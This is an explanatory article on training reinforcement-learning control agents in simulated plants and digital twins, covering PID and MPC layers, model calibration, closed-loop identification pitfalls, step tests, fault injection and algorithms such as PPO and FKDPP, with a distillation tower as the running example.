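# Training industrial control agents in simulated plants and showing operators their behaviour before deployment

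## Plant control, simulated plants and the route to deployment

An industrial control agent is software that reads a plant's measurements and repeatedly chooses what the plant should do next, such as what temperature a heater should hold or how far a valve should open. Developers usually train these agents by trial and error in a computer model of the plant, then show engineers and operators how the trained agent behaves before it controls real equipment. It is still an open question how much this training and these demonstrations can establish about the real plant, especially its safety.

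A distillation tower, for example, separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The mixture enters partway up the tower, a heater at the bottom drives vapour upwards, the component that boils more easily leaves at the top, and the heavier one collects as liquid in the base. If this liquid rises too far, it floods the lower part of the tower and separation stops, and if it drops too far, the pumps underneath run dry. Valves on the lines in and out keep the level between these limits.

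### The layers of control

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic control loop in its 2023 guide to securing plant control systems. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares it with a set-point (the target value) and computes a correction, and an actuator, here a valve, applies it. The controller on a tower like this is almost certainly a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Its output is the sum of three terms, based on the present gap between level and set-point, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), most controllers in the chemical industry use PID because a plant responds almost linearly near its steady state and PID is easy to implement. However, PID's performance depends on its tuning, and it struggles with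 strongly nonlinear processes that have no steady state.

Loops can also nest. The level controller can move the valve indirectly, by passing a flow set-point to a faster flow controller that moves it. Engineers call this a cascade. The same pattern recurs up the control hierarchy, with one layer writing the set-points of the layer below.

Many plants add model predictive control (MPC), either above the PID loops or in place of some of them. At each step, an MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how the tower would respond to different sequences of future moves. It picks the sequence that best meets the control objective while keeping every variable within its limits, makes only the first move, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. A PID loop on the level responds only to the level, whereas an MPC controller can balance level against product purity.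 MPC needs more computation than PID, and its performance depends on the quality of its model.

The operator supervises all of this from the screens of the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that carry out routine control across the site. From these screens, the operator can change a set-point, or switch a loop to manual and move the valve directly.

An interlock shuts the feed valve if the level passes a fixed high mark, whatever command the PID loop, the MPC or the operator has just sent. For serious hazards, engineers put this protection in a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the process to a safe state when it crosses a predetermined threshold. NIST notes that such a system is often independent of routine control, so that a failure in one does not impair the other. Some newer products combine the two, so independence needs to be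 checked at each plant.

### Where a control agent sits

A control agent usually takes over part of the operator's job. It chooses set-points, and the control loops beneath it carry them out. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) illustrates this arrangement in simulation. An agent built on a large language model proposes two purity targets every five minutes, a limiter restricts how fast the targets may change, and only the ordinary control layer moves the valves.

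Developers often restrict the agent's choices further. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses a system in which the agent may only switch each unit off or run it at one of two preset temperatures. This made real operation steadier but gave up some of the savings a freer agent might have found. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the PID controller running the process and uses the learned agent to find good parameters for it, again on a simulated benchmark.

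One exception is a butadiene tower in Japan. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a Control Global article sponsored by the project's technology partner, Yokogawa, describes an agent there that computes the settings operators used to enter by hand, apparently for the valves themselves. Language-model agents seldom control set-points in working plants. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes the industrial ones as mostly coordinating work and making recommendations.

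Most of the agents above use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. The *state* is everything about the tower at a given moment that affects what happens next. In Rosenthal's simulated column, the state consists of 82 numbers, which give the composition and quantity of liquid at each of 41 points. A real tower has far fewer instruments than that, so a real agent works from observations, a partial and noisy view of the state. An *action* is anything the agent may choose, such as a new level set-point. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. A developer might subtract a little for every centimetre of level error, a little more for steam, and a great deal for impure product. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states or observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

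Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the problem in terms of costs to minimise. With the sign reversed, so that low cost becomes high reward, it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\right],\qquad u_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid x_t,u_t)$$

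Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the action, $\pi$ the policy and $r$ the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $p$ gives the probability of each next state. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random outcomes, so a rare disaster has little effect on it unless the developer gives that disaster a very large penalty.

The term $p$ is the plant's response. During training in simulation, $p$ comes from the simulation, so the resulting policy is the best one found for the simulation. Developers vary the feed or the weather inside the model, but Bloor and colleagues point out that uncertainty within a given set of equations differs from doubt about whether those equations describe reality.

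### Simulated plants and digital twins

Training on the tower itself is impractical, even though $p$ would be right by definition, because it would be risky and take far too long. An untrained policy learns by trial and error, moving the set-points more or less at random. On a live tower, this would spoil product and trip interlocks, and it could damage equipment. At one decision every 15 minutes, a tower offers about 35,000 decisions a year, so a training run of a million decisions, which is common in reinforcement learning, would last more than 28 years.

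A simulated plant is any computer model that returns the plant's predicted response to an action. It can run much faster than real time, and developers can start it from a flooded base as often as they like. An agent that writes set-points acts on the tower through the PID loops, so the model has to include those loops as well as the physics. The energy-system model in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* contains the supervisory and local control logic alongside the physical components. Its developers also calibrated it by adjusting its parameters to match recorded data from the real system. They wanted to narrow the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how a policy performs in the simulated plant and how it performs in the real one.

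Many people would call such a model a digital twin, but *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a committee report from the US National Academies, defines the term more strictly. A digital twin must mimic the structure, context and behaviour of a particular system, take in new data as that system changes, predict beyond the data it already has, and inform decisions that have value. The committee treats two-way interaction as central: data from the tower update the model, and the model's output changes how people or machines run the tower. A model that engineers fitted once and then left alone does not qualify, however detailed it is. A digital twin can use a simplified model, provided it is fit for its purpose.

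Actual usage is much looser. The term emerged around 2010 at NASA, where it meant an extremely realistic simulation that mirrored the life of one particular vehicle, and it has since spread to factories, hospitals and cities. Several people who briefed the National Academies committee told it that the digital twin "has no common agreed definition", and the committee reports a widespread feeling that publicity had outrun the evidence of success. Rosenthal's paper is a handy example of the drift. Its "process twin" is a Python version of a standard benchmark column, and there is no physical tower for it to be the twin of. (Model predictive control, which nobody markets as a twin, arguably comes closer, because it has combined a model with live data in a feedback loop for decades.)

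For a control agent, updating is the part of the definition that matters most in practice, because the plant changes as heat exchangers foul and maintenance crews replace valves. A model that matched the tower in spring may no longer match it by autumn, and the case for a policy trained in that model may no longer hold.

### From the model to the plant

The usual route to deployment begins with the simulated plant. Engineers build it from their knowledge of the process and from the historian, the database of past measurements, set-points and alarms. Developers then train the agent in it. Process engineers review the trained policy by running it through situations they understand, such as a change of feed or a loss of steam, and judging whether its actions make sense. This review must be able to reject the policy. On the ENEOS project, according to Control Global, the team went back to training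 whenever the agent's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

Next the agent receives live data without having control. In shadow mode it computes actions that nobody carries out. The tower responds to the operator's moves, so this mode doesn't show where an hour of the agent's own moves would have led. In advisory mode the agent recommends actions and a human decides whether to enter them, so it reveals the consequences of only the moves that person accepts. ENEOS ran its agent in this mode for six months. The word "demonstration" covers all of these displays before the agent has control, from a replay in the simulated plant to months of live advice.

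In the last stage, called closed loop, the agent's actions go to the plant without a human approving each one. (Control engineers also call an ordinary PID loop "closed", but they mean that its output feeds back into its input.) Engineers normally limit the agent with fixed rules, written in conventional code, that keep each set-point within a permitted range and cap how far it may move in one step. The interlocks stay active, and the operator can switch the agent off.

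Official advice follows the same order but is more cautious about the last step, closed-loop control, which is the goal for a company that wants the savings. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine government agencies released in December 2025, advises plant owners to test first on dedicated equipment, where crude models are acceptable because they allow quick iteration, then on more realistic systems that include real control hardware, and only then in production. It also advises them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

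### What a demonstration may have to prove

Someone who watches an agent run a simulated tower for a week without trouble may conclude that the agent performs well, that it stays within its limits, or that the plant will be safe with it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

Good performance means doing better on average over a period of operation, for example by using less steam than the operators did or holding a level steadier than MPC did. A simulation can support a claim of good performance fairly directly if its model is accurate in the conditions the plant runs in most of the time, because errors in rare conditions barely change the average.

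Because an agent must stay within limits at every step, Bloor and colleagues write this requirement as a constraint separate from the cost. At each step, the state must lie in the permitted region with at least a stated probability. It is easy to set that probability too low. Even a 99.9 per cent chance of compliance per decision permits, on average, a breach about every ten days if the agent makes a decision every 15 minutes. Bloor and colleagues also warn that the common mathematical framework for reinforcement learning with constraints typically enforces them only in expectation, which is not enough for most engineering systems. Standard formulations, they add, do not by themselves address the stability guarantees that control engineers expect. Fixed rules outside the agent give some protection. A clamp guarantees that the level *set-point* stays between 40 and 60 per cent, but the level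 itself still depends on how the tower behaves.

Safety depends on the whole plant, including its people and protective equipment. The agencies' guidance uses "safety" only to mean functional safety, the prevention of physical harm to people and property. If a tower's level gauge sticks at a normal reading, the agent can keep the measured level within limits and collect its reward while the tower fills with liquid. Preventing harm then depends on a separate sensor wired to an interlock, and on an operator noticing that more liquid is flowing in than out. The simulated plant may not include the sensor and interlock, the operator, or a gauge that can stick. The National Academies committee defines validation as measuring a model's accuracy for its intended uses, so validating a model for saving steam at normal throughput does not validate it for testing safety when a gauge fails.

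A clumsy agent on a tower with sound interlocks might well be safe but wasteful, shutting down production every few days. A good agent can create a slower problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. After two years of excellent performance, handing the tower back to its operator could therefore be a less reliable fallback than it was on the first day.

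## Building a simulated plant from set-points and operating records

Engineers simulating the distillation tower usually start with the historian, which stores each measurement, valve position and set-point as a series of timed values under a named tag. A large site can have tens of thousands of tags. The model needs the tags that the agent will read or write, those that describe outside influences such as the feed and the weather, and those used to calculate the reward.

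Engineers have to keep the level set-point, the measured level and the valve position as separate variables. A model given only set-points as inputs learns the combined response of the tower, the valve and the PID loop, which changes whenever the loop is retuned. Engineers also need the tag that records whether the loop was in automatic or manual, because the set-point has no effect in manual.

Then they clean the data by removing readings from frozen sensors, maintenance periods and shutdowns. This improves the fit, but it also removes much of the historian's already limited data on how the plant behaves when something goes wrong.

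The remaining tags rarely line up in time. A flow reading may arrive every second, while a laboratory purity result may arrive hours after sampling. If the valve's timestamps run two minutes late, the temperature can appear to respond before the valve moves. *Automated and Systematic Digital Twins Testing for Industrial Processes* (Ma, Younis and colleagues, 2023) describes a Swedish forge where the data server could lag or lose readings and updated tags at different intervals. The paper's software waits until it has power, temperature, position and speed readings for the whole furnace, then stores them together as one snapshot.

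### Physics, data or both

A physics-based model starts from conservation laws: whatever enters the tower must either leave it or accumulate in it. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, wrote a very small one for a miniature greenhouse, a box about half a metre wide with a heater and a fan:

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{H}{\rho V C_p}-\frac{F\,(T-T_{amb})}{V}$$

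Here $T$ is the temperature inside, $T_{amb}$ the temperature outside, $H$ the heater's power and $F$ the airflow through the fan. The air has volume $V$, density $\rho$ and specific heat $C_p$. The first term is the heating and the second is the cooling by the fan.

This equation doesn't depend on the range of past data, so it should work about as well at 45°C as at 25°C if its assumptions still hold. One assumption is that the walls lose no heat. A real box loses more heat through its walls as it gets hotter, so the error from this assumption grows as the temperature rises beyond the range of past data.

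According to *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026), a first-principles model has few free parameters, which lets it extrapolate well beyond the operating data and keeps it interpretable. But building and maintaining one takes more process knowledge than companies often have. If the equations leave out something important, there may be no parameter values that make the model's best operating point match the plant's. More detailed models also take more computing time. When conditions vary within the equipment, engineers solve partial differential equations approximately on a grid of points, as described in *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A fine grid can make the simulation too slow for training an agent.

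A data-driven model learns the plant's response from operating records, with little or no physics. It may be a linear formula on recent temperatures and valve positions, or a neural network with thousands of weights. It can capture effects that nobody wrote down, such as the heat lost through the greenhouse walls. However, Dake and colleagues warn that such models degrade rapidly outside the range of their data and do not preserve conservation laws. A data-driven model of a tower could predict more product than the feed contains, and an agent rewarded for product would steer towards those conditions.

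Hybrid models keep the known physics and learn the rest from data. Rasheed and colleagues add a learned correction to the greenhouse equation. Dake and colleagues keep the material balances of a chemical plant and use neural networks only for the reaction rates, which engineers can seldom derive from first principles. *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025) uses two networks, one to infer intermediate quantities and one to correct an imperfect physical model.

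Hybrid models seem to extrapolate better, although the published tests are not demanding. In *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026), every model followed the reaction closely within the training period. Beyond that period, a network that predicted each time step from the previous one became unreliable, a network that learned continuous rates of change did better, and the hybrid followed the reference simulation most closely. That simulation was itself a mechanistic model, so the comparison did not involve a real reactor.

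The greenhouse tests used real hardware. Rasheed and colleagues report that the hybrid gave the best balance of accuracy, generalisation and computational demand. For the extrapolation tests, they trained the models on temperatures up to 29.7°C. The three test runs peaked at 30.3, 30.0 and 33.3°C, so two of them exceeded the training range by less than one degree. These results give some support for using a hybrid slightly outside the recorded range, but very little for using one to simulate a flooded tower. A hybrid's material balance ensures that it conserves mass, but its learned reaction rate comes from a neural network and can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

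### Calibration and held-out testing

Whatever the type, the model has parameters that engineers must set, such as how well a heat exchanger transfers heat. The standard method is least squares. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the calibration loss for a digital twin as

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \left\| W\,(m_t-\hat m_t)\right\|^2$$

where $m_t$ is the list of measurements at time $t$, $\hat m_t$ the model's prediction of them, and $W$ a set of weights that lets errors in safety-critical quantities count for more. If the recorded temperatures are 80, 82 and 85 degrees and the model predicts 81, 82 and 83, the errors are −1, 0 and 2, and the unweighted loss is 5. A computer then adjusts the parameters until the loss stops falling.

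The estimate a calibration search reaches can depend on its starting value. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, recalibrated the model of a desktop-sized gantry crane whose true top speed was 0.282 metres per second. When they started the search from the speed in the crane's planned trajectory, the estimates averaged 0.294 with a standard deviation of 0.024. When they started 10 per cent lower, the average was 0.279 and the standard deviation 0.01. This search estimated only one parameter, and a model of a distillation tower can easily have dozens of them.

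Next, engineers test the model on records it has not seen, which should come from a later period than the training data. If they instead hold out minutes at random, almost every test minute has a near-identical neighbour in the training data. Rasheed and colleagues therefore split their main dataset by time, using the first 80 per cent for training and the rest for validation.

The model should also run for many steps without being corrected by plant measurements. The temperature one minute from now is usually close to the temperature now, so even a poor model can look accurate one minute ahead. The model gets no corrections while an agent trains in it, because each simulated minute starts from the previous one. The greenhouse tests reproduced this by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

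A model can pass all of these checks and still recommend poor set-points. Dake and colleagues used a simulated vinyl acetate plant as the "real" plant, so that they knew its most profitable operating point exactly. They trained a hybrid model and a fully data-driven one on its output. Both reproduced the measurements accurately, and retraining from different random starting weights barely changed their predictions, which engineers would normally take as a sign of reliability. The researchers then searched each model for its most profitable set-points. Although the plant had only one optimum, the trained models had many false ones, and the worst of these would have cut the plant's profit by nearly 30 per cent with the hybrid model and over 50 per cent with the data-driven one.

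Even with noise-free data and starting weights that gave the right optimum, further training could still shift the weights to values that gave a much worse optimum.

Profit in this plant is only 7.4 per cent of revenue, so losing 30 per cent of it means losing about 2 per cent of revenue, which fairly small prediction errors can cause. But the way the loss arises should still worry anyone training an agent, because an optimiser looks for the conditions in which the model predicts the best result, and some of those predictions are favourable only because the model is wrong there. Dake and colleagues tested conventional optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, but an agent that practises for a million steps also searches for high reward.

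### A perfect fit with the wrong sign

The models in that experiment had unusually good data because the researchers moved the plant's inputs in deliberate steps. Operators normally hold the tower in a narrow band, so operating records contain little variation to learn from. Most of the operators' moves also respond to a disturbance that is already changing the result.

Suppose the temperature $y$ on one tray of the tower depends on the steam valve $u$ and on a disturbance $d$, extra cold feed that no instrument measures. All three are deviations from their normal values, and the true response is

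$$y = 2u-3d$$

Opening the valve by one unit warms the tray by two degrees, and one unit of extra cold feed cools it by three. The operators hear about the cold feed from the unit upstream and open the valve by one unit for each unit of it, so $u=d$. Substituting this into the true response gives

$$y = 2u-3u=-u$$

On a day with two units of extra cold feed, the historian therefore shows the valve two units further open than normal and the tray two degrees colder. Fitting tray temperature to valve opening by least squares gives a slope of exactly −1. The model fits every training record and every held-out record, including later ones, for as long as the operators keep their habit. But it predicts that opening the valve cools the tray, when opening it actually warms the tray.

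If an agent uses this model on a day when $d$ is zero and the tray should be two degrees warmer, it closes the valve by two units. The tray cools by four degrees and is now six degrees below the target. The agent closes the valve by another six units, which leaves the tray eighteen degrees below. The gap triples with every move until the valve is shut, a clamp stops the agent or an interlock trips.

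The slope in the records depends on the operators as much as on the tower. If they respond with $u=kd$, the fitted slope is $2-3/k$. With $k=1.5$ they cancel the disturbance perfectly, the temperature never moves, and the model finds that the valve has no effect at all. (So more skilful operators can leave less useful records.) Real operators are less regular than this, and some of their moves have nothing to do with $d$. If $e$ stands for those moves, so that $u=d+e$, the slope becomes

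$$2-3\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Even the sign is wrong until the variance of the unrelated moves exceeds half that of the disturbance.

Installing an instrument for $d$ would help only if the records also included times when the valve and the feed moved separately. As long as $u=d$ in every record, the formula $y=au+bd$ fits perfectly for any $a$ and $b$ that add up to −1, and the true pair, $a=2$ and $b=-3$, is just one of infinitely many.

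Physical knowledge helps more. An engineer could work out from a heat balance that $a$ should be about 2. A model that used this value but left out $d$ would have the right sign, but would miss the recorded temperature by three degrees for every unit of valve movement. Anyone choosing between models by held-out error would therefore reject it in favour of the model with the wrong sign.

The example is idealized, but control engineers know the problem well. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) explains that feedback makes a plant's inputs correlate with its disturbances. This correlation biases the estimates from most standard algorithms in one widely used family, according to *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013). *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) adds that engineers may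 be unable to determine some parameters while the controller is running, even if they could determine them uniquely with it disconnected. Whether they can depends on what they know about the controller and which inputs they can move.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023). They call a twin correct if it predicts the right distribution of outcomes for every possible sequence of actions. If the people who generated the records sometimes did something other than a given sequence, then, without further assumptions, even infinitely many records cannot establish what that sequence would have led to. One such assumption is that nothing outside the records influenced both the action and the outcome, and the cold feed violates it. They think the assumption may be reasonable in some low-level physics and engineering settings,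 where the recorded state and action fully determine the next state. A tower with 20 thermometers and a variable feed is probably not such a setting.

### Step tests

A step test breaks the link between the valve and the disturbance. Engineers move the valve by a fixed amount, for no reason connected with what the tower is doing, and watch what happens. In the example, let the operators keep their habit while the engineers add an extra movement $s$, so that $u=d+s$. Then

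$$y=2(d+s)-3d=-d+2s$$

A step of one unit warms the tray by two degrees, but the fitted model predicted that it would cool the tray by one. The step immediately exposes an error that testing the model on years of held-out records did not reveal.

A single step can still give a misleading result. If two units of extra cold feed arrived during the test, they would cancel the warming, and the valve would again seem to do nothing. Engineers can repeat the step at random times so that the disturbances average out. They also have to prevent the control system from undoing the test, since a PID loop that holds the tray temperature will move the valve back. *Teaching data-driven control* (2023) describes one solution, which is to add the test signal to the controller's output and fit the model to the combined behaviour of the plant and controller.

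Engineers often build plant models for control from dedicated tests like these. The tests cost money because a large tower may take hours to settle after each step and may make poor product meanwhile, so engineers keep the steps small and few. The tests still seem well worth doing for an agent's training simulation, since the agent will move the valve for reasons the operators never had. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the twin must predict how actions affect the quantities that matter for the decision. A twin can have low error on passive records and still get every one of those effects wrong.

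Cornish and colleagues use operating records to identify some inaccurate twins without step tests. They take the occasions when people followed a given sequence of actions and use the recorded outcomes. For all other occasions, they substitute first the worst possible outcome and then the best, and average the outcomes each time. The true average must lie between these two averages, so a twin whose average falls outside them is wrong, whatever the hidden disturbances were.

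The interval can be too wide to be a useful test. If operators followed the sequence in 5 per cent of comparable cases, the interval covers 95 per cent of the possible range, and almost any twin passes. The method is therefore least able to detect errors in how a twin responds to novel actions, which an agent is likely to try. It was applied to a simulator of human physiology, using hospital records. It also needs many independent histories, which an intensive care unit has but a single continuously running tower lacks.

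### Inventing the dangerous states

Operating records contain few examples of a tower flooding, because nobody steps a valve far enough to cause it. A well-run tower may flood once in several years, and somebody may have deleted that day when cleaning the data. Interlocks further reduce the data on dangerous conditions by stopping the feed before the level gets that high. Planned departures from steady operation, such as start-ups, shutdowns and changes of product grade, are also difficult. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) notes that operators still run most of these, and that they can take a plant through regions where disturbances are harder to manage.

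Some researchers prefer to train agents directly on historical data instead of in a simulated plant. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) favours this approach because realistic chemical behaviour is hard to capture in a simulator. It avoids simulator errors but doesn't supply the states missing from the records. *HOFLON* (2025), which describes such a method for start-ups and grade changes, identifies the main difficulty as estimating the value of combinations of state and action that never occurred in the records.

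Engineers can add events to a simulated plant that are missing from the operating records. To add a disturbance, they vary the inputs, for example by replaying a recorded feed change at twice its size. They add sensor noise to the level reading and leave the simulated level unchanged. One line of code can simulate a stuck gauge by repeating the last reading while the simulated level keeps changing. To simulate a fouled heat exchanger, they lower its heat-transfer parameter.

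The consequences of the fault are much harder to simulate correctly. Suppose the gauge has stuck, the base of the tower has 10 cubic metres of spare volume, and inflow exceeds outflow by 20 cubic metres an hour. The overflow of the base in half an hour can be predicted reliably from conservation of mass. The simulator's predictions of what happens next to the trays, the product and the pumps rely on equations that have never been tested against records from this tower. An agent trained on them therefore learns to recover from a flood as the engineers imagine it, which may differ from a real one.

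The engineers also choose how often each fault occurs. An agent that meets a stuck gauge in one training run out of ten has much more reason to prepare for it than an agent that meets one in ten thousand. The engineers usually have to guess the real frequency as well.

Ordinary noise is easier to simulate, but still not easy. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) points out that simulated data often lack the noise, variability and rare events of real data, and that injected noise rarely captures the full complexity of real operation. Programmers usually draw a new random error for each reading, and these errors cancel out over an hour, whereas a real gauge that has drifted by 3 per cent will still be wrong at the end of the shift. Developers often respond by training the agent on many versions of the plant with different parameters, which protects against the kinds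 of error they chose to vary.

### Testing a twin against the live plant

A good calibration also goes out of date, so some teams test the twin continuously while the plant runs. The forge where Ma and colleagues worked, Bharat Forge Kilsta in Karlskoga, heats steel bars in a furnace with five zones of electric induction coils. When something downstream stops, the furnace switches to a holding mode that uses less power and rolls the bars slowly back and forth. VikingAnalytics built the twin, which is also used to train a reinforcement-learning agent that sets the coil power. Researchers from Karlstad University and the research institute RISE, with a co-author from the forge, designed the test and reported the errors.

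Their software starts the twin from one snapshot of the real furnace. It works out from the bar's movement how much time passed before the next snapshot, runs the twin for that long and compares the result with what the sensors actually measured. Then it starts again from the newer snapshot. Ma and colleagues report these errors for three sensors:

| Sensor | Normal production | Holding mode |
|---|---|---|
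| Bar position | −2.5 to 1 mm | −3 to 2 mm |
| Temperature, zone 1 | −15 to 10°C, about 85% of them between −4 and 5°C | About 65% between −4 and 5°C |
| Temperature, zone 2 | −70 to 30°C, with a peak near −45°C | −90 to 40°C, mostly near −80°C and 0°C |

The twin tracks movement well and the temperature in zone 2 badly. A peak near −45°C is a bias rather than random scatter, and an agent that trained against it could learn power settings for a furnace that doesn't exist. The authors offer several explanations. The real coil power may have changed between snapshots while the twin held it constant, which would be a flaw in the test. Some real sensors may be poorly calibrated. The twin also ignores heat conduction inside the bar, although the sensors see only its surface. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the error figures alone don't show which is right. Because the twin restarts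 from real data at every snapshot, the figures also say little about how far it would wander over a whole simulated shift. (The paper does not evaluate the agent.)

The model's builders must also decide how much error to accept. Mertens and Denil set the limit at the largest error from ten normal runs of their crane, then imitated worn bearings by raising the model's top speed by between 2 and 20 per cent. The average relative error in the cart's position detected the mismatch from 2 per cent upwards. The more familiar root-mean-square error in position detected it only from 10 per cent, and another measure missed even large mismatches. All of these measures had worked in an earlier, fully simulated trial of a different fault. Mertens and Denil conclude that a simulation study is a poor guide to which measures will work on the real machine.

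Live industrial data make such limits harder to set. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) explains that the usual statistical thresholds often assume independent readings or stable conditions, but successive readings from a plant depend on one another and conditions change. Correct answers to compare with may also arrive late or need a person to supply them. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026), which covers computer networks, has users set the tolerances and the rules for discarding failed runs before they collect any data. They then run the same test on the real network and the twin at the same time. On a plant, setting tolerances first would prevent a team from loosening them after seeing the results, for example to accept −45°C.

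Continuous testing catches drift, but it would not catch the wrong-sign model of the tower. That model passes every live test while the operators keep setting $u=d$, and fails only when the agent takes over and departs from that rule. To find the error sooner, the live test has to include some deliberate valve moves. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) describes a method that includes such trials. It replays measured data through the twin to refine the parameters, then uses the twin to estimate how informative different candidate policies would be, and considers this when choosing what to try next on the real system. On an operating tower, every such trial would still need limits on how far it could move the valve, and these would have to come from something other than the twin under test.

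## Training an agent in the simulated plant

During training, the agent tries an action, the simulated plant returns the next state and a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. This cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times. Nearly all the computing happens before deployment, and the finished policy needs very little to run. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, counts this as an advantage over methods that solve an optimisation problem while the plant runs. However, because the policy is trained before deployment, it may already have the simulator's errors built in when it reaches the plant.

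### One training run

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes most of the choices made in developing an agent for a German heating network. Two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a storage tank supply a research factory with hot water. Every three minutes the agent picks one of three options for each of these four components, which makes 81 possible combinations.

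A training episode lasts one simulated week, or 3,360 decisions, so that it includes the daily cycle of electricity prices and the difference between weekdays and weekends. Each episode starts at a random point in the recorded data, with random storage temperatures within set ranges. The starting conditions vary because an agent that always started with a full tank might never learn what to do when the tank is empty.

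After each decision, the simulator returns a reward. To calculate it, the simulator subtracts the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance, as well as penalties for water that is too cold, switching units on, running them too briefly and ending the episode early.

The discount factor $\gamma$ largely determines whether storing heat is worthwhile. At three minutes per step, a saving one day from now counts for less than 1 per cent of the same saving today if $\gamma=0.99$, and about 62 per cent if $\gamma=0.999$. The developers searched over $\gamma$ and other training settings, and compared the results by undiscounted reward. The agent still made poor use of price changes. It switched the tank repeatedly between charging and discharging and left one of the heat and power units idle. The paper attributes this to missing forecasts, the reward weights and a discount factor that undervalued later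 rewards.

Training also needs a stopping rule. Developers can fix the number of episodes in advance, or stop when the reward on separate test episodes no longer improves and keep the best policy. They usually repeat the whole run with different settings. Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, say that this trial and error takes a large part of the time needed to get reinforcement learning working.

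A reward curve that rises and levels off does not show whether the simulator is right. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compared learning in simulators whose mass parameter was wrong by 10, 30 and 100 per cent. The scores for the whole learning curve were −90.8, −88.6 and −90.8, close to the −91.3 with the correct mass, because the agents had adapted to the wrong physics.

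### How the policy changes

The heating-network agent uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. The current policy runs for a batch of decisions, choosing partly at random so that it tries different actions. A second neural network, the critic, estimates how much reward usually follows each state. If an action led to more reward than the critic estimated, it has a positive *advantage*. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

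One lucky result could push the policy too far, so PPO maximises a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_t\mid x_t)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the old policy charged the tank with probability 0.30 and charging had a positive advantage. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective stops increasing once the new policy's probability of charging passes 0.36. The algorithm makes a few passes over the batch, discards it and collects another. The clipping only restrains how fast the policy changes, so after a thousand updates the policy can still choose extreme set-points.

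Discarding every batch of samples is practical in a fast simulator but not on real equipment. Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) is meant to learn from far fewer samples. Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018, according to World of Industries. It extends KDPP, a kernel version of dynamic policy programming that Cui designed for robots and described in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (2017).

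The "dynamic policy programming" part estimates the long-term reward $Q(x,u)$ of each action $u$ in state $x$, and charges the new policy for departing from the old one. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this charge has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(u\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(u\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,Q(x,u)}$$

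The number $\eta$ controls the size of the change. If five valve moves each have probability 0.2 and one is worth 1 more than the rest, its probability rises to 0.29 with $\eta=0.5$ and to 0.97 with $\eta=5$. Small steps keep the next samples close to the last ones, where the estimates of $Q$ are based on some data.

The "kernel" part estimates $Q$ for a new situation from its similarity to stored samples. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of stored samples, and much less on the number of measurements in each one. Cui used KDPP to teach a robot hand to unscrew a bottle cap, a task with 32 state variables and 625 possible actions.

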